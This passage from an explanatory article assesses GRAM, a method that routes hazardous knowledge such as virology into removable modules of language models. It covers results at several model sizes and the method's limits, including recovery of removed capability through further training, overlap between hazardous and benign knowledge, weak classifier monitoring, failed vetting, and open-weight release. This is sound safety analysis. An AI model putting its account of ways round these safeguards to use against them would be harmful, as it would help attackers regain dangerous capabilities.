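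GRAM also removed sensitive capabilities more effectively when labels were missing. The team discarded half the labels from the training data of 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, whereas GRAM trained on it with every module on. After the capabilities were removed, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60 on the sensitive domains, against 0.85 for both alternatives, and 0.96 on general text, against 0.99 for filtering.

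But a ratio of 0.60 means the restricted model predicted sensitive text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Much of that performance presumably comes from general skill at reading papers and code. Log-loss doesn't measure how much comes from hazardous knowledge, and the researchers did not test whether the model could answer dangerous questions.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with model size. GRAM and LoRA both performed much like filtering at every size. As the models grew, the restricted versions fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed domains, but stayed close to it on general text. The team ran each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology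 when it was meant to retain that subject, which the team attributes to a change in how gradients were combined during training.

The gap widens only in relative terms. Larger models were still better at the removed domains in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker benefits from the absolute level. The improved resistance to further training also depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of text, and one who collected more text could recover more of the removed capability. The half million tokens used for recovery amounted to 1.3% of a domain's training data for the model with 800 million parameters, but only about 0.2% for the model with 5 billion.

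As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly reported using selective gradient masking or GRAM in a deployed model. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. One obstacle is that nobody yet knows how the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would affect the separation. That training could move hazardous knowledge back into the core, for example if it included many conversations about virology.

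### What separate versions cannot solve

Knowledge that the hazardous and benign subjects share must be stored in the core or in the module. If the core contains the benign answer from the two-bit example, every user of the public version learns 0.531 bits about the hazardous one. If the developer labels text about the benign answer as hazardous, much of that knowledge goes into the module. Ordinary users then lose it because their module is off, while vetted users can keep it. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when the subjects overlap substantially.

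A public version may also reconstruct what its missing module contained. In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one reply to this concern was that a provider can monitor the material users supply and intervene before the model produces dangerous instructions. That is a reasonable defence for a hosted model, but it again relies on classifiers, whose weaknesses were one reason for removing the knowledge.

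Vetting can also fail. In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*), so scientific credentials alone are not enough to justify access. An honest user may also lose control of an account or publish an answer without recognising the danger. Two users with access to different modules can pool what they learn, so a developer who grants access by domain must also consider what users could learn by combining them.

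None of this helps a developer who publishes the weights. If the download includes the modules, anyone can switch them on. If the developer deletes them first, everyone gets the restricted version, and the funnel applies to both honest and malicious users. That version must also withstand further training. In the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, further training undid most of the effect of filtering and took few resources. A developer could later publish the virology module for researchers who need it, but could not withdraw it afterward.
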